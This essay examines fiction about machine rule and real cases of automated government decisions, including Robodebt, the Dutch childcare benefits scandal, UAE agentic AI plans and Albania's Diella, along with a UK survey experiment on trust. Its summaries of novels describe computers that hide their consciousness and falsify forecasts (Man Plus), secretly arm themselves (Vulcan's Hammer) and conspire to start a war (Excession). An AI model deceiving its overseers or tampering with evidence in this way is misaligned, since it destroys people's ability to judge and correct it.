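The Congress blames Bakst for testifying against Hines and for later asking Multivac to help with research that could breed people who accept its rule without question. Both accusations are true, but the Congress has misread his purpose. Bakst says Multivac already had the facts about Hines, so silence would only have made him an accessory. Noreen answers that Multivac would have suspended the sentence without a human witness. Bakst replies that it would not be lenient about an attack on itself. The general rules of Multivac's justice seem to be well known, but neither of them can check whether it makes an exception for such attacks.

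A true but misleading charge also ruins Dill. At a meeting of Unity's directors in Geneva, he faces an indictment for treason for withholding information about the Healers from Vulcan 3. He did withhold it, but because Vulcan 2 had advised him that its successor would order the rebels' mass execution. Vulcan 2 had founded the Healers and so had an interest in protecting them, but Vulcan 3's later conduct suggests that the advice was right.

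Dill had tried to protect people by withholding information from Vulcan 3, but the computer noticed the gap in its data, worked out that somebody was hiding something, and secretly built weapons. In "The Evitable Conflict" Mackenzie claimed that a Machine would catch a false fact by comparing it with everything else it knew. Dick extends this claim to missing facts and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that a machine has reason to distrust officials who keep it ignorant, and that they can't reassure it without revealing the secret.

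Levin's rebels blame UniComp for a tyranny that a man invented. Even the programmers, who live in an underground city beneath the computer, don't program it. Wei, who started the system and lives on by having his head transplanted onto young bodies, keeps that privilege for himself. Just before he dies he admits why: "there's joy in having it". This is very close to the danger Wiener described in his reply to Dubarle, that a few people would use a machine to control the rest. The rebels were still right to target UniComp, because Wei could not have governed without it.

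In *Player Piano*, it is harder to say who is to blame. The rebels break machines, while the managers who profit from them stay largely out of reach. Paul and his fellow engineer Finnerty admit in the ruins of the factory that they helped to build many of the machines they have turned against. Finnerty's explanation, as LitCharts summarises it, is that people find change exciting and will always work towards improvement. If he is right, no villain took the workers' jobs, and engineers would simply build new machines to replace the ones the rebels destroyed.

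### The attack and what it wins

The Ghost Shirts plan to march in every state and wreck the factories while an engineer, Bud Calhoun, blows up EPICAC. They take Ilium, Paul's home town in New York, but fail to take Pittsburgh and most other major cities, and EPICAC survives. In Ilium the crowd smashes nearly every machine it finds, whatever its purpose. The police threaten to cut the town off from the country for six months unless it hands over the leaders within six hours. A rebel shoots down the helicopter broadcasting the ultimatum.

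Paul and the others come to like the idea of isolation because they think they could prove in six months that people can live without machines. Then they drive through the town and find people repairing them. A crowd around a broken soft-drink dispenser cheers when somebody makes it work, though hardly anyone likes the orange drink it sells. The leaders surrender. To Paul's surprise, Lasher says he always knew the revolt would fail and that it was enough to have tried.

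The people at the dispenser are doing skilled work that others need, which EPICAC's economy had taken from them. This is easy to miss if the scene is read as a joke about human stupidity. They never objected to machines as such. They would probably have accepted a country full of machines that still needed people to repair them, but nobody in the Society thought to ask for that.

*Vulcan's Hammer* ends in a more conventional victory. The Geneva meeting becomes a brawl in which Dill dies, and the directors split for and against Vulcan 3. Barris escapes to New York, joins Father Fields and helps to destroy the computer. The rebels needed people inside the government, but gain them only when Vulcan 3 threatens the officials too. Unity's dictatorship falls with the machine. The Healers presumably want at least that, though Dick says little about who will now make the decisions, or how.

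After the programmers take Chip in, he trusts nobody, waits, and works to gain Wei's confidence. He even lets them replace his one green eye, the flaw that had always marked him out, with a brown one. Nine months later, another party of rebels arrives with explosives. Chip slips away while the programmers welcome them, fights Wei, who dies of a gunshot, and blows up UniComp.

Chip knows what he wants, but he decides for everybody else on Earth. A defender could reply that he had no way to ask them, since people under the drugs could not give a meaningful answer. That is a good reason to stop the treatments, but a weaker reason to destroy a computer that also prevents hunger and most diseases before anyone has arranged to do its work. Keeping UniComp and changing its instructions would have been better, but only Wei could program it, and he would not have agreed. The novel ends before the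 population has had time to react, with Chip flying home through daytime rain, which UniComp had allowed only at night.

Bakst defeats Multivac by understanding how it works. He has studied its network as a mathematical game and claims to have shown that any such network, however much spare capacity it has, contains at least one point where all the currents can meet under particular circumstances. If someone disconnects that point while they meet, overloads will spread until everything fails. The point is in Denver and Multivac guards it, so Bakst needs Multivac to be both trusting and distracted. He gives it a genetics problem so large that Multivac tells him even listing the possible gene combinations would take longer than the universe will last. Bakst proposes a shortcut using probabilities and suggests that the work could help breed a more contented humanity.

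The bait works because Multivac is benevolent. By its ethics, nothing may stand in the way of human happiness, and people would be happiest if they accepted Multivac. It therefore puts almost all its effort into the problem and runs the world with what is left. It has also told Bakst that it has not finished analysing why so many people fail to understand it. In most of the other stories the machine understands people who cannot understand it, but here Bakst has that advantage over Multivac.

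He walks up and pulls a joint apart. The machinery's hum stops, and he tells the images of the 14 members of Congress that Multivac is beyond repair and that they are free. Nobody answers. Asimov ends the story with the man's uncertain question, "Isn't that what you want?"

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction reads the story as questioning whether such a rebellion is desirable or necessary, and the ending supports that reading. The silence is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because the members are stupefied, as anyone would be, and the robots in the distance are still working. Noreen had earlier explained, sensibly, that she wanted people to direct the robots, farms and factories themselves. She thought they would do it well enough, and better with practice. The rebellion is doubtful because everyone else had no say in it. The Congress elected itself, Bakst acted without even its consent,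 and together they have made an irreversible choice for five million people. They saw Multivac's rule as illegitimate, but they had no more legitimacy in ending it.

### Finding the culprit in weather, transport and the courts

Some later stories focus less on whether a machine should rule than on who caused a particular disaster. In Neal Shusterman's *Arc of a Scythe* novels (2016 to 2019), a benevolent AI called the Thunderhead manages the climate and nearly everything else. The law forbids it to interfere with the scythes, humans who kill people to limit a population that no longer dies naturally. When a scythe called Goddard sinks the island city of Endura, the Thunderhead could stop him but obeys the law. The public blames Rowan Damisch, a young man who has been killing corrupt scythes. The Thunderhead then stops speaking to everyone except one person. People used to its answers suffer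 from its silence, and few want to be rid of it.

In the film *Geostorm* (2017), a network of satellites controls the climate until it freezes an Afghan village and sets off a disaster in Hong Kong. Its designer, Jake Lawson, must find out whether it has malfunctioned or someone has tampered with it. Unlike most people who accuse governments of making storms, he can inspect the equipment. The president, who holds the shutdown codes, comes under suspicion, but the culprit is his secretary of state, who wants to kill everyone ahead of him in the line of succession. After Lawson and his brother expose the plot, the network resumes operating under international control, and no character questions whether a system that one official could turn into a weapon should exist.

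In Ada Palmer's *Terra Ignota* novels (from 2016), humans do the work of an opaque AI. Flying cars carry people across the world in a few hours, and the system depends on "set-sets", humans trained from infancy to process data as computers do. A movement opposed to set-sets regards the training as child abuse. Set-sets can answer questions, but nobody without their training perceives what they perceive, so in practice they are about as opaque as a learned model. For generations, the household that runs the cars has secretly arranged deaths, some of them by car crash, to keep the world stable, with the knowledge of several political leaders. People who fear the set-sets are right that the cars are dangerous, but they look for the danger in the controllers' strange minds and miss the politicians who use them. The exposure of the killings helps cause a world war.

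In Timur Bekmambetov's film *Mercy* (2026), an AI judge tries a detective for the murder of his wife. He has 90 minutes to prove his innocence to a system he once championed. The system presumes he is guilty, but it lets him search cameras and files across the city during the trial, which gives him far more evidence than most defendants have. He can contest the decision from inside the system, which none of the rebels in the older stories could do.

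### Stories that defend machine rule

Some of the revolt stories already make the case for the machines. In Asimov's story, Bakst asks Noreen whether she remembers the twentieth century. He reflects that human judges would have convicted Hines more quickly and less fairly, and punished him more crudely. Hines loses his work permit for two years, a light sentence for attacking the world government. Despite Wei's vanity, Levin's society has no war or hunger.

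In Mark Clifton and Frank Riley's *They'd Rather Be Right* (1954), which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls strongly pro-computer, the fault lies with the people who distrust the machine. Its computer, Bossy, can make the old young again, but only if they give up their fixed beliefs, and most would rather be right. Unlike the treatment in Levin's *This Perfect Day*, Bossy's is voluntary, which is a large point in its favour. Yet the novel leaves little room for a reasonable refusal, because it treats doubt about Bossy as a sign of the closed mind that Bossy cures, much as advisers in Levin's novel treat a wish to choose as a fault.

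In Frederik Pohl's *Man Plus* (1976), the government turns an astronaut into a cyborg who can live on Mars, because computer forecasts show that a colony will reduce the danger of a world war. The narrators turn out to be the computers, which have become conscious, hidden the fact, and tampered with the forecasts so that people would build a refuge for themselves and the computers. In Algis Budrys's *Michaelmas* (1977), a famous television journalist secretly guides world affairs with the help of Domino, an artificial intelligence that can enter almost any network. In both novels, the hidden rulers plausibly do some good. But Pohl's computers corrupt the only evidence by which anyone could judge them, and the public in Budrys's novel cannot remove the journalist because it doesn't know that he rules.

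Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, describe a better answer to distrust. Machines called Minds run the ships and vast artificial habitats of a rich civilisation, and everybody knows it. People can move to another habitat or leave the Culture. When the Culture votes to go to war, a group that disagrees breaks away. Minds could read human thoughts, but custom forbids it, and the other Minds shun a ship that does so.

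Banks also gives the opposing case to a serious character. Horza, the hero of the first novel, fights for the Culture's enemies because he thinks its people have surrendered their future to machines. A later novel, *Excession* (1996), partly supports his view, since a group of Minds conspires to provoke a war they believe is morally necessary. Humans cannot uncover the plot, and other Minds investigate it. The freedom to leave mainly protects people who already distrust the Minds, so it does little for a contented citizen whom they are deceiving.

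| Work | Function delegated | Source of opacity | Who is blamed | Form of resistance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Machine Stops" (1909) | Life support and government | Knowledge split among specialists | Imagined meddlers | Complaints, then prayer | The underground civilisation dies |
| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | World economy | Machines designed by machines | Society for Humanity | Suspected disobedience | The Machines stay in control |
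| *Player Piano* (1952) | Economic planning | Huge calculations, closed technical elite | The machines; Paul as "saboteur" | Uprising and machine-breaking | Defeat; people repair the machines |
| *They'd Rather Be Right* (1954) | Medicine | A mind unlike its makers' | Bossy and its builders | Public fear, refusal of treatment | Bossy's makers offer it to everyone |
| *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) | World policy | Restricted access, withheld data | Dill | Revolt founded by an older computer | Vulcan 3 and Unity fall |
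| *This Perfect Day* (1970) | Medicine, work, family life | Drugs and hidden rulers | UniComp | Escape, infiltration, sabotage | UniComp destroyed; public reaction unknown |
| "The Life and Times of Multivac" (1975) | Justice and the economy | Complexity, which Bakst masters | Bakst | Talk, then sabotage by a trusted man | Multivac destroyed; the rebels fall silent |
| *Man Plus* (1976) | Forecasts behind space policy | Conscious computers in hiding | Nobody | None | The Mars project succeeds |
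| *Michaelmas* (1977) | World affairs, unofficially | Secret rule | Nobody suspects the real ruler | None from the public | Michaelmas keeps his power |
| Culture novels (from 1987) | Nearly everything | Minds far beyond human ability | The Minds, by Horza | Foreign war, secession, leaving | The Culture survives |
| *Arc of a Scythe* (2016 to 2019) | Climate and most government | Scythes' secrecy; the Thunderhead's silence | Rowan, for Goddard's crime | Rebellion against the scythes | The scythes lose their role |
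| *Terra Ignota* (from 2016) | Transport | Specialised minds, secret killings | Set-sets | Campaigns against set-sets | Exposure and world war |
| *Geostorm* (2017) | Weather | Hidden sabotage | First a malfunction, then the president | Investigation by insiders | Network restored under international control |
| *Mercy* (2026) | Criminal trials | Machine judgement under a time limit | The detective | Defence within the trial | The detective clears himself |

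## How governments hand over decisions, and where the reasons are lost

Villafranca, the engineer in "The Evitable Conflict", could not prove what the Machine had told him because nobody could find the papers. Real governments usually keep the papers, and official inquiries have read some of them, so a decision can be traced step by step. An agency collects data about a person, and software turns it into a score or a sum of money. The person gets a letter, may have to pay a penalty, and can appeal. Decisions in Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal both followed these steps. The reason for the decision was lost at a different step in each case, and only the Dutch case involved anything like AI.

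### Robodebt: an average in place of a payslip

In the scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money back from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme began with pilots in 2015 and ended in November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) was an official inquiry that could compel departments to produce documents. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in the overview of its report (quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023).

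For years the Department of Human Services had already compared the income that recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch was a reason to look at the file. Officers checked about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies. They raised a debt only after contacting the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asking the employer for details.

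Under Robodebt, the government could raise a debt from the tax office's figure alone unless the recipient disproved it. The government planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years. It expected the budget package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the scheme itself. Saving that much required handling most cases without officials. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its officers had once checked in a year.

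The calculation went wrong because Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, whereas the tax record gave one total for a longer period. The software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in that period. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, then loses her job and lives on benefit for the other 13. She truthfully declares that she earned nothing in those fortnights. Her employer reports A$26,000 and gives the whole year as the period of employment, which the rules allowed. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system counts A$1,000 of undeclared income for each fortnight she was on benefit, or A$13,000 in all.

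Her supposed debt depends on the benefit rules. If, for illustration, she could earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit and then lost 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar, the imaginary income would produce a debt of A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 in total. The average also understates her pay during the months when she was working. That cancels the error in her income over the year, but it doesn't reduce her debt, because she was drawing no benefit in those months.

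This system used arithmetic rather than AI. The total and the division were correct, but the department wrongly assumed that people earn the same amount every fortnight. That is roughly true of someone with a steady job, but not of many people who need benefits. An expert who reported to the commission points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the assumption fails for students in particular, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Anyone with a calculator and a few payslips could have found the error if they had known that the department was averaging income.

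### The letter, the penalty and the appeal

Most recipients did not know that the department would average their income and use the result to raise a debt. The first letter gave an income figure and a period and instructed them to respond online. Many people confirmed the figure because it was what they had earned that year, and the commission found that nobody had warned them how the department would use it. The woman in the example would have been right to confirm her A$26,000, but doing so would have helped create a false debt.

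Staff had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letter to make people use the website. Some letters went to addresses that recipients had moved out of years before. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, and the department also used averaging for those who did not. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

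The debt notice stated what the person owed but not how the department had calculated it, so this was the step where the reason was lost to the recipient. The opacity was shallow in Müller's sense, because the department knew the formula and could have printed it in a sentence.

The department also added a 10% "recovery fee" to debts, assuming that a recipient with a debt must have failed to report a change in income. In the example, this would add A$552.50 for a failure that never happened. The department could deduct the money from current benefits, take it from tax refunds or send debt collectors. To stop this, recipients had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months.

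The reason had also been lost earlier, inside the government. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a minute noting the department's advice that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards omitted these warnings and did not mention averaging, the scheme's central calculation. It also falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet approved the scheme on the basis of this proposal.

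An appeal should recover the reason for a decision, because the agency has to defend it before someone independent. This happened in individual cases. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records numerous decisions in which the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal struck down the use of averaging. The scheme continued anyway, probably in part because a win helped only the person who had appealed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance rulings with significant legal conclusions, which would let later appellants use them.

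Other checks also failed. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials first gave him a new legal opinion in favour of averaging and withheld the 2014 advice against it. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints a preface by the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, who lists the Ombudsman's office and the tribunal among the institutions that did not hinder the scheme.

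Sources differ on how many people Robodebt affected. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, while Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The gap may be partly because one figure counts people who received notices and the other counts people with unlawful debts. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based on averaging. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts the final cost to the government at A$565 million.

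The commission recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. Publishing Robodebt's rule would probably have ended the scheme, since the flaw is obvious once the rule is stated. The government promised to consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The lawyer Terry Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, thinks such reforms protect individual rights better than before but do little about the structural causes of the harm. Robodebt partly supports his view, since its officials had the correct legal advice and went ahead anyway.

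### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of formal childcare for about 583,000 households, according to the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. A branch of the tax office grants the money and claims it back when it thinks parents were not entitled to it. For years it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros each, as DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

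A *risk classification model* scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes it as self-learning, meaning that it could change how it worked without anyone programming the change. A high score sent the application to an official for an extra check, so formally the model only advised.

Nationality was one of the risk factors. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that the tax office was up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for supervision, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). The data protection authority treated the use of dual nationality as discrimination and a breach of privacy law, and fined the finance minister €2.75 million in November 2021, in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021).

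Poorer families also scored high. DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud* reports a finding by the broadcaster RTL Nieuws that 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores belonged to households with an income below €20,000. That figure is hard to interpret without the share of such households among all applicants. There may also have been a legitimate reason to flag them, since poorer parents receive larger allowances and errors in their applications can cost the state more.

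The tax office's secret blacklists are harder to defend. For two decades, the office recorded "signals" of possible fraud, including unsubstantiated ones, and an entry raised the person's risk score for childcare benefit. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, people could not find out why they were on the list or defend themselves. An official could thus record a rumour that a colleague would see years later only as part of a risk score.

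In the Dutch case, the reason was lost at the scoring stage, a step earlier than in Robodebt. Amnesty International reports that the officials who checked high-scoring applications did not know what had made the scores high. They had the authority to clear a parent but lacked the information to judge whether the suspicion had any basis, so the check fell short of human review. An Australian official could at least have explained how the department calculated a debt.

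### What the Dutch model did not do

Officials used the model to select whom to check, but they made the fraud accusations themselves, and the model did not set the amount to repay. For years, officials and the courts read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not account for part of the costs might have to repay the whole year's allowance. When parents appealed, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld judgments against them. In DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), Aleid Wolfsen, the chairman of the data protection authority, accuses the court of discrimination.

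A parliamentary inquiry reached a similar view in 2024. BTW Media summarises the inquiry's account of a connected system in which politicians pressed for tougher enforcement, laws left agencies little discretion, officials treated signals as grounds for suspicion, and judges let harsh outcomes stand. It warns against looking for a single technical cause.

The model and the blacklists largely explain which families suffered, but law and official practice explain why the harm was so severe. If the tax office had replaced the model with a lottery, foreign and poor parents would have faced fewer checks, and the discrimination in selection would have ended. But the families selected would still have faced the same demand for a whole year's money and the same courts. If the office had kept the biased model but officials had asked for missing receipts and charged parents only what they owed, foreign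 parents would still have had good reason to complain, but few of them would have been ruined.

The Dutch government stopped using the model in 2020. Looking back on 2023, however, the data protection authority saw hardly any improvement and warned that agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms, according to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reports.

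### Why a good test accuses mostly innocent people

Even without bias or harsh laws, a fraud test can flag more innocent people than cheats, because fraud is rare. In an invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 benefit recipients cheat, and the agency's test catches 90% of the cheats but wrongly flags 5% of honest recipients. The test flags 900 cheats and 4,950 of the 99,000 honest recipients, so about 85% of the 5,850 people it flags are innocent.

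Statisticians call this the *base-rate problem*. The test sounds accurate, but honest recipients outnumber cheats by 99 to one, so even with a small error rate it wrongly flags more honest people than there are cheats. An improved test that wrongly flagged only 1% of honest people would still flag 990 of them, more than the 900 cheats it catches. The rarer fraud is, the larger the share of flagged people who are innocent. With 100 cheats instead of 1,000 and the original error rates, that share would be 98%. Holmes wrote in her preface that the evidence before the Robodebt commission showed that fraud in the welfare system was tiny.

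The test is still useful. If officials picked 5,850 files at random, they would find about 58 cheats instead of 900. An agency with few inspectors can reasonably use a score to decide which files to open first. But a flag means only that a file is worth opening, since most flagged people have done nothing wrong. If an official phones to ask for a receipt, each of the 4,950 innocent people loses about an hour. If the agency stops their payments or demands money because of the flag, the same errors can push thousands of innocent families into debt.

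Bias changes which families are wrongly accused. Suppose a fifth of the recipients have a foreign background and cheat exactly as often as everyone else, but the test wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones among them and 5% of the others. This group would then receive a third of all false accusations. A flag would also be weaker evidence against them, since about 8% of the flagged people with a foreign background would be cheats, compared with 15% of the rest. An official who cannot see where a score comes from cannot allow for this and would, if anything, tend to take the extra flags as a sign that this group cheats more.

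### The United Arab Emirates: half of government in two years

Australia and the Netherlands automated parts of their benefit systems as a routine measure against fraud, without announcing that they were handing power to machines. The United Arab Emirates announced its handover publicly on 23 April 2026, when its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, presented a plan to move 50% of government sectors and services to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". According to the official text, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the change. The text sets no limit on errors and mentions no route of appeal.

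A minister who faces that assessment has a stronger reason to report new agents than to report their mistakes. The 50% target is also hard to define precisely. Officials plan to use self-assessment to help determine whether a system qualifies as agentic, according to Gulf News' *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations*. If each service counts once, renewing a number plate reservation contributes as much to the target as deciding who may work in the country.

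Progress so far has largely been in routine transactions. The state news agency WAM reports in *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) that Abu Dhabi's service platform renews certain licences without waiting for a request, and that in July Ajman became the first emirate to have an AI agent renew a trade licence. Dubai's electricity and water authority claims to have made 16 of its 21 services autonomous in less than 90 days, though 13 of the 16 depend on one framework for reconciling payments. WAM gives no figure for how much of the government as a whole has made the change, and a state agency is unlikely to dwell on failures.

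Opacity matters little in most of these cases, because someone whose licence arrives on time does not ask for the reason. It will matter more when a system refuses something, which the next stage makes more likely. On 25 November the Cabinet reviewed the launch plan for Mira, an AI assistant through which people will deal with federal departments from March 2027. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) lists work permits, passports, health care and education among its first uses. Officials call Mira a "concierge", so it may simply pass requests to the department that decides. But a foreign worker who loses a permit will want to know whether Mira or the department made the decision, and why.

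That could be difficult to find out. Gokulan (2026) reports in *UAE's next AI leap* that at the same meeting the Cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform on which departments will build and run their agents, and that two days later the government named 17 outside partners who will supply it with models and other technology. A refusal might then involve a department's rules, a shared platform and a company's model, with nobody able to explain all of it.

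As a safeguard, a government guide from August 2026 tells designers to explain the steps of a transaction, obtain consent before acting and inform people of what the system has done. Asianet Newsable's *UAE launches agentic AI project to transform 50% of govt operations* quotes a guiding principle, "human leads, AI enables", which is slightly at odds with April's promise of autonomous decisions. Requiring consent protects people against an agent that acts on its own initiative, but explaining the steps protects them less. The Robodebt recipients who logged on and confirmed their income had followed the steps they were given, but nobody had explained the calculation to them.

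The strategy that the Cabinet approved in November also aims to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). A literal 90% improvement in accuracy is impossible for any service that already gets more than about 53% of its cases right. Presumably the aim is to cut errors by 90%, but the public can't check whether that happens without knowing how many errors each service makes now.

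### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has made a bolder announcement about a single function, but may have delegated much less. On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system with an actor's face and voice, as the minister for public procurement, the buying of goods and services from private companies. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025). The ministries would gradually hand Diella the power to award contracts, but Firstpost noted that the government had not disclosed how much human oversight there would be. A week later the avatar told parliament it was "not here to replace people" (Semini, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, 2025).

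Using software to award contracts makes some sense, because officials can sell contracts when they have discretion, and software has no use for a bribe. But people still write the criteria, enter the bids and maintain the program, and a bidder can bribe them instead. If nobody outside can see why one bid beat another, that kind of fraud may be harder to detect than a crooked official's. Prosecutors have since brought a corruption case against heads of the agency that built Diella. The charges do not prove guilt or show that anyone tampered with the system, but they do make the promise of incorruptible tenders harder to trust.

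In September 2026, a year after the promise, Diella's role in procurement was still unclear. The Council of Ministers credits it with 972,000 interactions up to September 2025, when it was a virtual assistant on the e-Albania portal for public services, in a description reproduced in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. The description also mentions easier access to services and the digitisation of documents, but not tenders.

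The actor, Anila Bisha, says she agreed to lend her face and voice only to that assistant. In February 2026 she asked a court to suspend the minister, and the government called her lawsuit meaningless, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). The article also quotes Rama's joke about Diella: "She is my daughter and she is very loyal to her father." Wiener would have recognised the worry behind the joke, that a machine that favours no one in a ministry may still serve whoever controls it.

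Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament from the Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request without ruling on its merits. Its reasons, published on 9 November, are mainly technical. The decrees addressed one person and laid down no general rules, so the court could not review them as it would a law, and the members had no standing to bring a dispute over the powers of other institutions.

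The court described Diella as a tool for processing procurement data, a platform without legal personality that cannot act independently, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). The rules on who may become a minister therefore do not apply to it. Two judges disagreed, arguing that the office requires a physical person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026). ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out that the majority's ruling leaves the appointment in force without confirming that it is constitutional.

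The court's majority said that responsibility for Diella's work stays with the body or official to whom the law gives the power to decide, and that technology can neither transfer that power nor excuse its holder. The court also said that agencies must be able to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data.

A company that loses a tender should therefore know which official to sue. But if that official has only a ranking from the platform, she will be answerable for a decision she cannot explain, much like the Dutch officials who opened a parent's file because of a high score.

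## What surveys and experiments show about distrust of AI in government

The public may not accept a machine's decisions even when a court has decided who is answerable for them. Researchers study acceptance mostly through polls and survey experiments. In a poll, they ask everyone the same question. In a survey experiment, they first give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same government office, so any difference in the groups' answers is probably due to the descriptions.

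Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, used this method to study how people react when AI takes over official work. They started from principal-agent theory, which covers what happens when someone gives a task to an agent they cannot fully monitor. Cofone and Strandburg treat the government agency as the agent, but here the agent is the AI system and the public is the ultimate principal. The researchers drew three concerns from the theory: officials may become unable to manage without the system (dependency), people may be unable to challenge it (contestability), and nobody may be able to tell how it decides (assessability). They predicted "failure by success", in which efficient AI makes a government more popular until people notice what they have given up.

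### A better service and a weaker sense of control

The researchers recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the answers of 1,198. The sample resembled the population in sex, age and political affiliation but was not random. Each person read three descriptions in random order, one each about tax returns, welfare applications and bail, and had to stay on each page for at least 30 seconds. Each description had five versions, and each person saw one of them, chosen at random.

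In the human version, officials are slow and make mistakes. They check tax returns by hand and take four to six weeks to process a standard welfare application, and judges set bail inconsistently because they get tired and have biases. In the favourable AI version, a system checks a tax return in seconds, often approves simple welfare applications within 24 hours, and gives judges a risk score that makes bail decisions more uniform.

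The other three versions repeat the favourable text and add a warning. In the dependency version, the tax office has laid off many of its auditors, and nobody left has the expertise to find the cause of errors in self-employed people's returns. In the contestability version, officials approve most of the system's tax assessments without reading them, and taxpayers have a right to a human reviewer only after going to court. In the assessability version, nobody knows what criteria the system uses, its manufacturer refuses to disclose them, and critics suspect a bias that no one can check.

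After each description, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with four statements. Two were about trusting the government, for example to make "quick and good decisions", and the other two were about losing control, for example to "anonymous forces beyond my control".

| Version | Trust in government | Felt loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
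| AI with benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits and low contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits and low assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

The favourable description raised trust by half a point, but it also made people feel that they had less control. Each of the three warnings lowered trust by about a full point, which left the efficient AI office less trusted than the slow human one. The warnings may have had nearly equal effects because people object equally to all three problems, or because they react to any bad news about AI, but the experiment does not show which.

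Of the people who read the human version, 45.4% wanted the state to use more AI. That share was only 23% among those who read the favourable AI version, perhaps because the system they had read about already met the demand. After a warning, between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted less AI. (The researchers also give 45.4% as the share of the human group who felt a lack of control, which may be a coincidence or a slip.)

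The rise in trust is hard to attribute to AI itself because no version described human officials who worked quickly, so the people who read about AI also read about a much better service. If the government had hired enough clerks to approve simple welfare claims in a day, trust might have risen just as much. The loss of control is stronger evidence about AI because it grew even though the service improved. A pre-test with 301 other people suggests one reason. Those who read the favourable version were more inclined than the human group to agree that the government could no longer function effectively without AI, even though the text had not warned them about dependency.

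The experiment also included no description of a human office with the same faults as the AI. Such a description might have lowered trust as much as the warnings about AI did.

Wuttke and colleagues describe their results as robust across tax, welfare and bail. The warnings did reduce the sense of control by at least a point in all three areas, but the results for trust are weaker in the welfare scenario. Compared with the human version, the dependency warning lowered trust there by 0.24 points and the contestability warning by 0.20, differences small enough that they could be due to chance. For tax, the same warnings lowered trust by 0.55 and 0.57 points. Only the assessability warning clearly reduced trust in the welfare scenario, by 0.40 points. People may have expected less of a welfare office already, since its human version had the lowest trust score of the three. But each of these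 comparisons uses only a third of the data, so it could easily miss a modest effect.

### AI that advises politicians and AI that replaces them

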